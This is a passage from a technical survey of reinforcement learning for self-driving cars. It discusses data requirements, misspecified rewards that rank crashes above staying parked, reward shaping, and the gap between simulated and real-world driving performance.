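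Chance adds to the cost, and it does so more as the policy improves. Suppose one version of the policy hits the van in 2% of attempts and another in 1%, and their returns are otherwise equal. Their average returns then differ by only one point, because a collision costs 100. The outcome of a single attempt varies far more than that. To make the difference Δ between the averages twice as large as its standard error, the number of attempts with each version has to be about

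$$n = \frac{4\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{4\,(196 + 99)}{1^2} \approx 1{,}200$$

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two returns. If the collision rates are 2 and 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives about 120,000 attempts with each version. Learning algorithms do not compare finished policies in this way, but they compute their updates from equally noisy returns. A policy that already drives well therefore needs much more experience for its next improvement than a beginner does.

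The number of possible situations also makes training harder. Distance and speed, each divided into ten steps, give 100 combinations. Adding the position and speed of ten other cars brings the total to 10²². A neural network can apply what it learned from similar combinations, so it does not need to encounter every one, but it still needs experience from enough different parts of the range. Kiran and colleagues point out that the observations are also unbalanced. A car spends most of its time in ordinary traffic, where it learns little about avoiding a crash.

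Algorithms also differ in how much use they make of each observation. PPO discards each batch of driving data after a few updates, because its estimates apply only to policies close to the one that collected the data. A method with a replay memory can reuse old experience, and one team whose paper Delavari and colleagues reviewed proposed replacing PPO with such a method for this reason. But the performance of one alternative depended on a single setting that controlled how the algorithm sampled its memory, and a poor choice made training settle too early on a bad policy. Model-based methods could reduce the need for experience further, but few of the CARLA studies use them. Delavari and colleagues say this is because model-free methods are easier to implement and have worked well in practice.

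Other remedies change what the agent learns from. Designers can add intermediate rewards or reuse a policy from a related task. They can also keep a second replay memory that contains only collisions, so that every round of training includes some. Starting from a policy learned by imitation helps too, but imitation also needs plenty of data. Kiran and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet, a Waymo system for which 30 million recorded examples were not enough, so its developers added artificial disturbances to the training data, including collisions and departures from the road.

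More training data does not always improve a driving network. Kuutti and colleagues describe a comparison of networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of data, in which the 10-hour network did best in most conditions. They explain that most of the extra hours showed typical driving, so rare situations made up a smaller share of the training data. These networks learned by imitation, but a reinforcement learner trained for a million simulated kilometres on quiet roads would probably have a similar problem.

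Simulation makes each attempt easier to run but doesn't reduce the number of attempts an algorithm needs. The robot arm that Kiran and colleagues describe learned largely from simulated images and needed 50 times fewer real-world attempts to reach comparable performance. For quadrotors and four-legged robots, simulated practice is now so easy to run that it hardly matters if the algorithm needs many attempts.

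Driving has benefited less evenly, partly because simulating realistic camera images of a busy street takes much more computing than producing a few numbers for distance and speed. Limited computing already cut training short for CARLA's developers in 2017, and Delavari and colleagues still found teams that left out richer image processing because they had too few graphics processors, or that ended training well before the policy had stopped improving. None of the four groups measured how far the computing needed to generate experience has fallen for driving as a whole.

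Experience that is easy to generate must also cover the right situations. A simulator can repeat a scene of a child running into the road a thousand times, but only if a person or a program creates that scene. Kiran and colleagues cite a method that varies the behaviour of simulated pedestrians and vehicles until it finds scenes that are difficult for the driving policy. Adding those scenes to an imitation learner's training data made it safer. This method only helps with dangers the simulator can represent.

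### How much the agreement proves

Kiran and colleagues cite Kuutti and colleagues, and Zhu and Zhao cite both. These three earlier surveys describe the same three designs for safer driving. The first design hands control to a reference driver when the learned policy is likely to depart from what that driver would do. The second uses learning for strategic choices and puts hard limits on the trajectory. The third combines learned steering with a conventional method that pushes the car away from obstacles.

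On validation, Kuutti and colleagues and Zhu and Zhao both write that simulation "can be used as a first step for performance and safety evaluation", and both then warn that small differences between simulator and reality can have drastic effects. The warning may well be right, but repeating it adds almost no evidence.

The survey by Delavari and colleagues is a better check because it tabulates what researchers did in a large set of CARLA papers. However, its list of limitations relies heavily on researchers' remarks about their own work. One team planned to add low-speed traffic to its tests, another meant to try a harder benchmark, and a third wanted more cameras. Each remark is credible, because the researchers know their systems and have little reason to invent a weakness. But they may prefer to mention weaknesses they can fix in their next paper, and may not notice the most serious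 ones. Readers also can't tell from these remarks how common a weakness is or how much harm it does.

Some of the reported gaps are based on measurements. For example, about 10% of the actions in one data set recorded from CARLA's built-in autopilot were poor, so any learner that treats every demonstration as correct also learns from the poor ones.

Delavari and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of studies remain confined to simulation, but this result was likely because their review admitted only papers that used the CARLA simulator. That rule excluded the private-road trial and the motorway tests. The older tables of Kuutti and colleagues are better evidence on this point because papers did not have to use a simulator to be included. In those tables too, only one of the seven speed controllers and none of the four reinforcement learning systems for combined steering and speed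 had been tested on a real vehicle.

The most persuasive evidence in the CARLA review is in its tables of what the papers rewarded and measured. Counting the studies listed there gives the following picture:

| What the study did | Studies listed |
|---|---|
| Reported the average reward in evaluation | 54 |
| Reported a success rate | 44 |
| Reported a collision rate | 35 |
| Penalised collisions in the reward | 72 |
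| Penalised traffic violations such as running a red light | 7 |

These figures are approximate, since Delavari and colleagues call the studies listed under each metric representative and may have left some out. Still, more papers appear under average reward than under collision rate. Each team designs its own reward, so a score of 800 in one paper can't be compared with a score of 800 in another, and neither score measures how often the car crashed. Whether the simulator is realistic is a further question.

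Few studies have a general penalty for traffic violations, though others penalise speeding or leaving the lane separately. Eight studies, including some with the general penalty, end the attempt when the car commits a violation, which also discourages violations if the car loses future reward. Even so, training gave most of these policies little direct incentive to obey red lights. The choice of maps was also narrow. Most studies used the first two CARLA towns, which have simple street layouts, and fewer used the maps with roundabouts or multi-lane highways.

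On this evidence, poor comparability and narrow testing are well-established gaps, at least for research in CARLA. Hand-made rewards that omit part of the driving task are also well documented. The surveys offer much weaker evidence on interpretability. They mainly argue that nobody can predict how a system will fail without understanding it, and they do not measure how often a lack of understanding let a dangerous fault go undetected. A survey can find that a safety guarantee is missing without counting accidents, because a guarantee requires an argument that the system is safe.

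### What has changed since 2020

Several gaps reported in the 2025 survey by Delavari and colleagues closely match those in earlier surveys. Kuutti and colleagues called for research on stopping at red lights and stop signs, and the 2025 survey still found few systems that enforce traffic rules. Kuutti and colleagues also described networks that swerve between left and right at a fork because they have no destination, and the 2025 survey describes controllers that stay in lane and avoid collisions but cannot drive to a chosen place. Zhu and Zhao found that studies of interaction involved only a few vehicles, and many of the later CARLA studies leave out cyclists and pedestrians.

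This does not quite prove that the gaps have not narrowed, because the 2025 list does not separate old studies from new ones, and some of its limitations may belong to systems that developers have since replaced. Work from outside the surveys gives a better idea of the progress. The difficulty of gathering training experience has fallen the most, especially for walking and flying robots. The simulation-to-reality gap has narrowed enough for companies to sell four-legged robots with learned controllers, and for a motorway speed policy to behave on the road much as it did in simulation. Neither result extends to a policy that drives through a city using camera images.

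Generalisation to new road layouts has also improved. In the 2026 self-play experiments, training on more maps made collisions far rarer, though only among cars that followed a formula. Validation on real roads, rewards that cover the whole driving task, and interaction with human drivers remain open problems in 2026.

Safety guarantees remain an open problem that more training does not solve, because, as Zhu and Zhao point out, a learned policy is at best statistically optimal over the situations it trained on. A hundred times more simulated driving can make collisions rarer on average, but it cannot establish that the policy will brake for a particular van.

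## Reward functions that misstate safe driving

A policy can maximise its reward and still drive dangerously if dangerous driving scores higher. Such a reward is misspecified, meaning that it ranks some behaviours differently from how the people affected would. More training does not fix this, and a stronger algorithm may only find the dangerous behaviour sooner.

A policy can also drive badly under a correct reward, because training ended too early or settled on a poor solution. To tell the two faults apart, an engineer can compare the return of the bad drive with the return of the same drive minus the mistake. In the van example, the car earns one point per metre and loses 100 for a collision. A car that brakes late and hits the van after 70 metres scores −30, and one that stops three metres short scores 67. The reward ranks these two correctly, so the late braking is a failure of training.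 But a car that stops half a metre from the van scores 69.5, and one that leaves a sensible five metres scores only 65. Here the fault lies in the reward. (A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which usually shows only when conditions change.)

### What a driving reward adds up

Most driving rewards are weighted sums. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a typical one:

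$$R = \beta_d\,\Delta s + \beta_s\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}} - \beta_c\,\frac{|y|}{w} + R_{\text{end}}$$

Here Δs is the progress along the lane since the last step, *v* is the speed, *y* is the distance from the lane centre and *w* is the lane width. The last term is a bonus for finishing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. Other designs add a comfort term, usually a penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The reward in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) includes a comfort term and a penalty for the estimated risk around the car. Some rewards also penalise traffic violations, such as running a red light.

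The weights in a reward function put progress and crashes on one scale, though they have no common unit. If a metre of progress earns one point and a crash loses ten, ten metres of progress offset a crash. Published rewards can also let progress outweigh a crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for reaching the goal, and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for driving off the road. If staying parked earns nothing, then on these amounts alone driving has the higher expected reward unless the chance of hitting a vehicle is at least 25/35, or 71%. This calculation leaves out the smaller rewards for speed and progress, and any safety mechanism outside the reward.

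### Nineteen papers and eight checks

The most thorough study of this problem is *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021). They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues. The 19 include the original CARLA paper and the 250-metre private-road trial. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the whole reward function, mostly by writing to the researchers. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the rest is only a warning.

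| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly used hints; none of the eight examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse drive scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving beats parking at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 failed |
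| Learnable loopholes | The agent finds bad behaviour that pays | No catastrophic case; one racing car kept to the track centre at the cost of a good line |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent behaved | All 8 teams that described their process |
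| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or time step | 9 of 10 papers |

The second check compares a hypothetical trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return because the reward for half a trip's progress outweighed the collision penalty.

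For the third check, Knox and colleagues calculated how many kilometres per collision a policy must achieve before driving scores better than parking. They compared the results with estimates for American drivers, including a rough one for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving above parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge that one by road standards.

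Trial-and-error design may explain why they found no spectacular loopholes, since designers would notice a car driving in circles and change the reward weights. But weights that produce decent behaviour from one algorithm after a short training run may produce different behaviour after a longer one. Weights chosen this way also make comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm the designer used to tune it.

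The sample is small and ends around 2020, and deciding which terms are hints takes judgement. The results of the second and third checks are harder to dispute because they follow by arithmetic from the rewards and don't depend on how well anyone trained a policy.

### The price of a crash

A simple reward shows how the third check works. Staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 100, and crashing costs 1,000. If *q* is the probability of a crash on a trip, driving beats parking as long as

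$$100\,(1-q) - 1000\,q > 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad q < \frac{100}{1100} \approx 9\%$$

On 10 km trips, that is one crash in 11 trips, or one per 110 km (105 km if the crash comes halfway through the trip, as Knox and colleagues assume). If the designer wants to tolerate at most one crash per 800,000 km, a target chosen for illustration, or one in 80,000 trips, the penalty has to rise from 1,000 to about 8 million.

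Under the same reward, a policy that always arrives scores better than one that crashes every 110 km, so the break-even rate does not predict how often a trained policy will crash. The relative size of the crash penalty matters when driving more safely reduces other rewards. Suppose following other cars more closely saves time worth one point per trip. A crash turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 1,000, a difference of 1,100 points, so closer following raises the average score if it adds less than one crash per 1,100 trips, or 11,000 km. With the penalty of 8 million, it raises the average score only if it adds less than one crash per 80 million km.

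Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward function in money, so that designers don't have to invent the weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which it uses to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. If a trip is worth $20 to its passenger, a fatal crash would then cancel the benefit of 580,000 trips. Other outcomes are harder to price. A traffic offence can lead to a fine, time in court or a prison sentence, and late braking may frighten a passenger even when it is safe.

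The usual objection to such large penalties is that the agent stops learning to drive. Early in training, an agent that crashes on half its trips has an expected return of −450 under the small penalty, so staying parked is already the better choice. Under the large penalty, driving is better than parking only once the agent crashes on fewer than one trip in 80,000, and it can't practice driving while parked. The large penalty also makes returns harder for the critic to estimate, because a single network has to cover values between −8 million and 100. An error of 0.01% at the lower end is 800 points, eight times the reward for arriving. And as the policy approaches its target, crashes become so rare that most training batches contain none.

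*DriveMind* (2025) describes two comparison policies whose reward functions contained penalties but no reward for driving, and says that this design makes standing still the best strategy. A third policy, whose large safety penalties outweighed the other terms in its reward, drove comfortably but often too cautiously. These cases give some support to the concern about excessive caution, but none of them tests a reward with a realistic crash penalty and a proper reward for arriving.

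Knox and colleagues reply that the agent could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, the collision penalty could start low to aid training and rise to its true value as the policy improves, so the final reward would still penalize crashes correctly. They leave testing this idea experimentally to future work. Another option is to remove collisions from the reward sum and limit them separately, although Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* that such methods often fail to reach zero violations.

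### Hints that change the task

Reward shaping gives the agent extra reward for behaviour that usually leads to a good result. It helps because the agent gets feedback long before it arrives or crashes. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its agent learned to drive safely even with the collision penalty set to zero, because a dense shaping reward steered it away from danger before a collision.

But the agent maximises the hints along with the rest of its reward. Suppose the car earns 0.1 points per decision for staying in the middle of its lane. At ten decisions a second, a minute spent waiting behind the broken-down van earns 60 points, and overtaking would interrupt those rewards. Knox and colleagues found a reward that penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

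One form of shaping avoids this. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999, and Knox and colleagues recommend work in this tradition. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential at each step:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

In the discounted sum of these terms over a whole episode, the potentials between the first and last states cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This depends on the starting state, not on the agent's actions, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

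In the van example, let the potential be −50 whenever the car must brake fully to avoid a collision, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, a car that enters this state immediately loses 50 points, which is a useful early warning. If it brakes and escapes, it gets the 50 points back. If it crashes, it also gets them back, because the potential returns to zero when the episode ends, but it loses the usual 100 points for crashing. A designer who omits returning the 50 points after a crash raises the total crash penalty to 150 and changes the task.

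The guarantee covers only how policies rank, so a badly chosen potential can still slow learning or lead to a worse result in the time available. This kind of shaping also doesn't repair the original reward. If a policy that crashes every 110 km is acceptable under the original reward, it is also acceptable under the shaped one. *DriveVLM-RL* states a different guarantee, that its reward preserves the learning algorithm's convergence properties. An algorithm can converge on the best policy for the shaped reward even if another policy would drive better.

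### A simpler reward and more training

In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues argue for removing most of the reward terms that hint at how to drive. They started from Roach, a widely used CARLA policy whose reward measures how close the car is to a target speed, position and direction computed by hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to wait through the green phase for the next red one. Many later stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached a green light.

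The replacement is built around a single quantity:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route the car completed in that step. Each factor *p* is 1 when the car follows a soft rule and lower when it doesn't. If the car covers 0.05% of the route while driving 4 km/h over the limit, the speeding factor of 0.5 reduces its reward to 0.025 points. If it is also within a second of a predicted collision, another factor of 0.5 reduces the reward to 0.0125. Serious errors, such as a collision, running a red light or leaving the road, end the episode, so the car loses the points it could still have earned. *T* is an extra penalty of one point for collisions and red lights. A complete route earns at most 100 points, so the car earns nothing extra by waiting at a light.

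The simple reward gives the agent less guidance, and the agent performed worse with it at first. That changed when Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batch, the set of recorded driving steps that PPO averages over for each update. The table gives the driving score, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction.

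| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the Roach reward and the larger mini-batch, the car stood still on many routes for a long phase of training, earning points for good position and direction. When training ended, it had only begun to accelerate and could not yet steer. Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. When Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps, the driving score rose from 31 to 64.

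On the same test, Roach scored 22, another reinforcement learner called Think2Drive scored 7, and the best imitation learner scored 62. A planner made of hand-written rules scored 73, helped by information about upcoming hazards that it read directly from the simulator. On nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded real traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 when other vehicles replayed their recordings and 90.6 when they reacted to it. The best rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1 under the same two conditions.

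Little of CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach comes directly from the reward. Better training settings alone raised Roach's score from 22 to 34, and the final CaRL policy also sees further and trained on 30 times as much data. With each reward at its better mini-batch size, CaRL's scored 38 and Roach's 34, a difference within the spread between training runs. The experiments do show that the simple reward made the larger training run possible. They cover only PPO in simulation, with perfect knowledge of the surroundings and on maps used in training.

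CaRL's reward also fails the parked-car check. A car that stays parked earns 0, while one that crashes halfway keeps up to 49 points. The penalty shrinks as the car gets closer to its destination, and a collision just before arrival loses barely more than one point. Discounting weakens the deterrent further. At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, progress half a minute away counts for only about 5% of its full value. Jaeger and colleagues achieved their aim of designing a reward that is highest for a perfect drive, both in training and on the benchmark. Knox and colleagues examine how a reward ranks imperfect policies, which matters because every driving policy so far is imperfect.

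Even this reward needed changes for nuPlan. Scenes there last 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early had no more reward to lose, so policies drove aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for surviving each step, worth 60 of the 100 points over a full scene. By simple arithmetic, a parked car now earns 60 points, more than the roughly 50 earned by a car that crashes halfway. But if crashes happen halfway on average, driving still earns more than parking until about 80% of trips end in a crash.

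CaRL's highest nuPlan scores, 93.9 and 93.1, came from a version whose reward again added up separate terms, in the same proportions as the benchmark. That version also trained on twice as much data, so the higher scores can't be credited to the reward alone. Jaeger and colleagues advise against this reward in general because the car went back to standing still in preliminary CARLA tests. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so it can't avoid driving.

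### Ranking the objectives

Another response is to rank the objectives instead of adding them together. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) puts safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Its network predicts the returns of every action separately for each objective. The method first discards actions that are clearly worse on safety than another available action. It then compares the remaining actions on risk, and so on down the list, so greater comfort cannot make up for a clear loss of safety.

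Under a strict priority order, the car would choose a tiny gain in clearance over any amount of progress, because the predictions are noisy and two actions almost never tie. It might never move. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore treat two actions as equal if their scores differ by less than a set tolerance. Suppose stopping scores 0 on safety, creeping forward −0.1 and driving on −0.9. With a tolerance of 0.2, stopping and creeping both remain options. If they also tie on risk and lane keeping, the car creeps forward because that makes more progress.

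The method was tested in CARLA at junctions that were new to the policy and had no traffic lights. The comparison policy learned from a weighted sum of the same reward terms.

| Traffic | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ordered | Success, weighted sum | Success, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 25% | 18% | 74% | 82% |
| Medium | 47% | 31% | 51% | 68% |
| Heavy | 54% | 35% | 43% | 64% |

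The improvement is large, although the averages cover only three training runs per method. A policy that collides at between a sixth and a third of junctions is still far from usable, so ranking safety first does not make the car safe. The ranking cannot help when every available action leads to a crash or when the network mispredicts the danger.

The tolerance also brings back part of the exchange rate, because within it progress can outweigh a small loss of safety, and somebody has to decide how small. Halving the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2 cut collisions in heavy traffic from 51% to 35%. Compared with the version that Abouelazm and colleagues call their best, a version that used the order only for choosing actions, and not for training, had slightly fewer collisions at all three traffic levels. It completed no more trips in light traffic and fewer in medium and heavy traffic. The differences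 in collisions are two to four percentage points, which is about as large as the variation between runs in light and medium traffic and smaller than that variation in heavy traffic. If these differences are real, somebody still has to weigh collisions against completed trips when choosing a policy.

### Learning the reward from people

Designers can also try to infer the reward from human behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which recorded human driving would score best. Unlike a policy copied from the recordings, an inferred reward could in principle also guide the car in situations that the recordings don't cover.

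Many different reward functions can fit the same driving recordings. If every driver brakes for a parked van, the reason could be a penalty for collisions, for closeness or for high speed near parked vehicles. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Methods that infer rewards from recordings therefore need extra assumptions to choose among them. The penalty for a crash is especially hard to infer because ordinary recordings contain few or no crashes. Crash-free driving is consistent with a penalty of either 80,000 or 8 million.

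Human drivers also do things that a designer would not want to reward. When Jaeger and colleagues scored the recorded human drives in nuPlan, speed-limit compliance was among the human drivers' weakest results, and almost all the automated planners did better on it. A reward inferred from those drives could easily treat mild speeding as desirable.

A second approach asks people which of two recorded drives, A and B, they prefer. A common model links their answers to the returns *G* of the two drives:

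$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}}$$

If drive A's return is two points higher than drive B's, the model predicts that 88% of people will choose A. Training adjusts the reward until such predictions match people's answers. This works well for choices that divide people, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. It is much less informative about crashes, because everyone prefers the drive without one. The model predicts near-unanimous answers whether the gap is 10 points or 10,000, so researchers can't learn from those answers how many safe trips should outweigh a collision. They would have to ask about risks, such as whether people would accept a certain chance of a crash in return for a shorter journey.

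Knox and colleagues point out that many methods for learning a reward function learn only the weights, so a person still chooses what to measure. A neural network can learn that too, but then nobody can read from the formula how much of one measure offsets another. Designers also cannot directly check a learned reward against the correct one, which is unknown. An engineer can still use the learned reward to score a trip that arrives, one that crashes halfway and one that never starts, then calculate the highest crash rate at which driving would score better on average than not starting. If the reward is a neural network, that rate applies only to the trips the engineer scored.

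## Differences between training and the road

A policy trained on a flawless reward can still fail on the road, because training covers only the situations, physics and sensor readings that the simulator produces. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy meets in training and those it meets in use. Four sources of failure matter for a learned driver, and fixing one may not fix another.

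### Four sources of failure

The car may respond differently from its simulated version. In the running example, a policy that starts braking fully 19 metres from the van stops three metres short of it. If the real brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car first travels another 2.8 metres, which is nearly the whole margin. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it hits the van at about 14 km/h. Sensors also differ between simulation and the road. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) starts from policies that receive a complete overhead map of the scene, drawn from CARLA's data, with separate layers for features such as lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. A real car with one front camera has to reconstruct that map from its images. The result is noisy, covers only what lies ahead and has holes behind anything that blocks the view.

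A situation that occurs on the road may be absent from training. If every simulated van was upright, the policy may have no useful response to one lying on its side, even if the car's brakes and sensors work perfectly. The motorway policy that slowed down on an open road had a similar fault because it had stopped encountering large gaps during training.

Other road users may not react the way simulated ones do. Suppose the self-driving car changes lanes eight metres ahead of a vehicle that is travelling 5 m/s faster. A simulated driver who immediately brakes at 5 m/s² closes only 2.5 metres of the gap before the speeds match, so the policy learns that such gaps are safe. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react closes 7.5 metres before braking, and then hits the car. Self-play training has a similar problem, because copies of one policy can settle on driving habits that people don't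 share.

Finally, noise or an adversary may disturb the inputs. If a radar reading is four metres too long, the car does not brake until the van is 15 metres away, and hits it at about 13 km/h. Dirt or a reflection could cause such an error by chance. An adversary chooses the disturbance to cause the most harm, for example by painting marks on the road.

### How small errors grow

In closed loop, one error can lead to more. At 50 km/h, a car heading half a degree off the direction of its lane drifts 12 cm sideways every second. A policy trained to recover from small offsets steers the car back, but without that training the car may drift further.

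This is where the quadratic worst case of Ross and colleagues comes from. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each of *T* steps and never recovers from an error. An error at step *t* then spoils all the remaining steps, so the expected number of bad steps is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\,T^2$$

which lies within their bound of *T*²ε. A drive twice as long has four times as many bad steps. If the policy always recovers within *k* steps, the total is at most about ε*kT*, and a drive twice as long has only twice as many. The ability to recover therefore matters as much as a low error rate.

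Huang and colleagues derive a guarantee for policies that move from simulator to vehicle, and it contains a similar square:

$$G_{\text{real}} \ \ge\ G_{\text{sim}} - C_1\,\varepsilon_{\text{image}} - C_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{control}} - \frac{C_3\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here *G* is the expected return. The two ε terms are the image-recognition software's error and a conventional controller's error in following the policy's commands. The last term depends on δ, the difference between the observations in training and on the road, which ranges from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The factor 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count towards the return. Huang and colleagues use a γ of 0.98, which makes this factor 50 and its square 2,500.

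The constants depend on the policy, the reward and the speed limit. If *C*₃ were equal to the largest reward available in one step, the last term would exceed the largest possible return (50 times that reward) once δ passed 2%, and the inequality would guarantee nothing. The inequality is more useful for identifying what engineers should improve than as a guarantee about a particular car.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, show errors accumulating in a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. They disturbed the inputs of several policies and recorded how much each acceleration command changed. In the episode they plot, many of the changes had no immediate effect, but together these changes put the car in the wrong place at the wrong time. All but one of the policies crashed while crossing the intersection, around steps 15 to 20.

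### What policies lose outside the simulator

In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the simulation-to-reality gap by running the same policies at three levels of realism. (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several cars learn together.) The first level is a simulation that carries out every command instantly and without noise. The second is a more detailed simulator they call a digital twin, which uses a vehicle model fitted to recordings of the real hardware and includes imperfect sensors and controls. The third is the hardware, model cars 22 cm long whose positions come from a ceiling camera. Three cars drove at a time, and the researchers did not retrain the policies between levels.

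| Setting | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Distance outside the lane per 100 m | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.37 | 46 m | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 39 m | 0.77 m/s |
| Model cars | 4.49 | 41 m | 0.73 m/s |

Collisions were twelve times as frequent with the model cars as in the simulation, but that ratio is very uncertain. Each setting had 27 runs of 18 seconds, or roughly 1.1 km of driving in total, so the simulation figure is based on about four collisions. Comparing the model cars with the digital twin is fairer, because both use a conventional controller to carry out the policy's plan and the simulation does not. Collisions were roughly twice as frequent with the model cars as in the digital twin. A few bad runs account for part of that difference. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, the rate rose from 1.47 in the digital twin to 2.45 with the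 model cars.

The policies also performed poorly in simulation, driving almost half the distance outside their lanes. They had trained only on an intersection, and the test added a motorway loop and ramps. In a trial with five model cars, the cars collided so often that Beerwerth and colleagues limited the experiment to three.

In *Sim2Real-AD*, much of the loss appears before the policy reaches a real vehicle. Huang and colleagues changed their CARLA policies in two stages. They replaced direct steering and pedal commands with a desired speed and path curvature, which a conventional controller can carry out on any vehicle. After a million or so training steps with these controls, they replaced the perfect overhead map with one reconstructed from a front camera and trained for another half a million. These are the results at the end of training for the policy that uses the *DriveVLM-RL* reward:

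| Setup | Distance per episode | Collision rate | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controls and perfect map | 236 m | 0.27 | 9.7 |
| New controls, perfect map | 132 m | 0.31 | 13.7 |
| New controls, reconstructed map | 86 m | 0.30 | 22.4 |

The collision rate in the third column barely changed after the transfer, even though the car covered little more than a third of the original distance and its collisions per kilometre more than doubled. On ten test routes in the town where it had trained, the final policy completed 27% without a collision or intervention. Policies with two other reward designs did no better, and the lowest success rate was 20%. The transferred policies each come from a single training run, so their ranking means little.

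Huang and colleagues then ran the policy on a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin. It followed another car, avoided an obstacle and handled a stop sign without any training on real driving data. Calibration took the engineers about half an hour. Separate software limited the speed to 15 km/h in the initial tests, kept the van within 0.8 metres of the lane centre and could trigger emergency braking. A safety driver could also take over. The tests showed that a policy trained in CARLA can drive a real van at low speed, which few projects had shown before. Huang and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and they report no failure rate for ordinary traffic.

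The gap is sometimes narrower. On Interstate 24, the cars' speeds closely matched the simulation, but that policy received only three numbers as input and never had to steer. By contrast, *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which tests agents on connected devices instead of cars, reports that an agent trained in simulation failed almost completely, with normalised scores below 0.03. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) warns that the policy that ranks higher in simulation may rank lower on the real car, because computing delays affect some policies more than others. A team that tests only the policy with the best simulator score would miss such a reversal.

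### Randomising, measuring and retraining

Domain randomisation trains one policy across many versions of the simulator. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\xi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

At the start of each episode, the program draws ξ, a list of settings such as tyre grip, brake delay and camera brightness, from a distribution *p* chosen by the engineer. The inner average is the expected return under those settings, and the outer average is taken over all possible draws of ξ. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction. The technique spread in robotics after Sadeghi and Levine used it for real-world navigation in 2017.

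Domain randomization relies on real conditions falling within the chosen range and on one policy coping with that whole range. Suppose maximum braking varies between 3 and 7 m/s² during training. At 50 km/h, a policy that cannot tell which value applies must start braking 32 metres from a stationary van, although 16 metres would be enough at 6 m/s². This is why, as *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) points out, ranges that are too broad produce overcautious policies that perform worse on the real system. A policy with memory can be somewhat less cautious by braking lightly, measuring how fast the car slows and adjusting. Some walking robots similarly use past sensor readings to infer that a surface is slippery.

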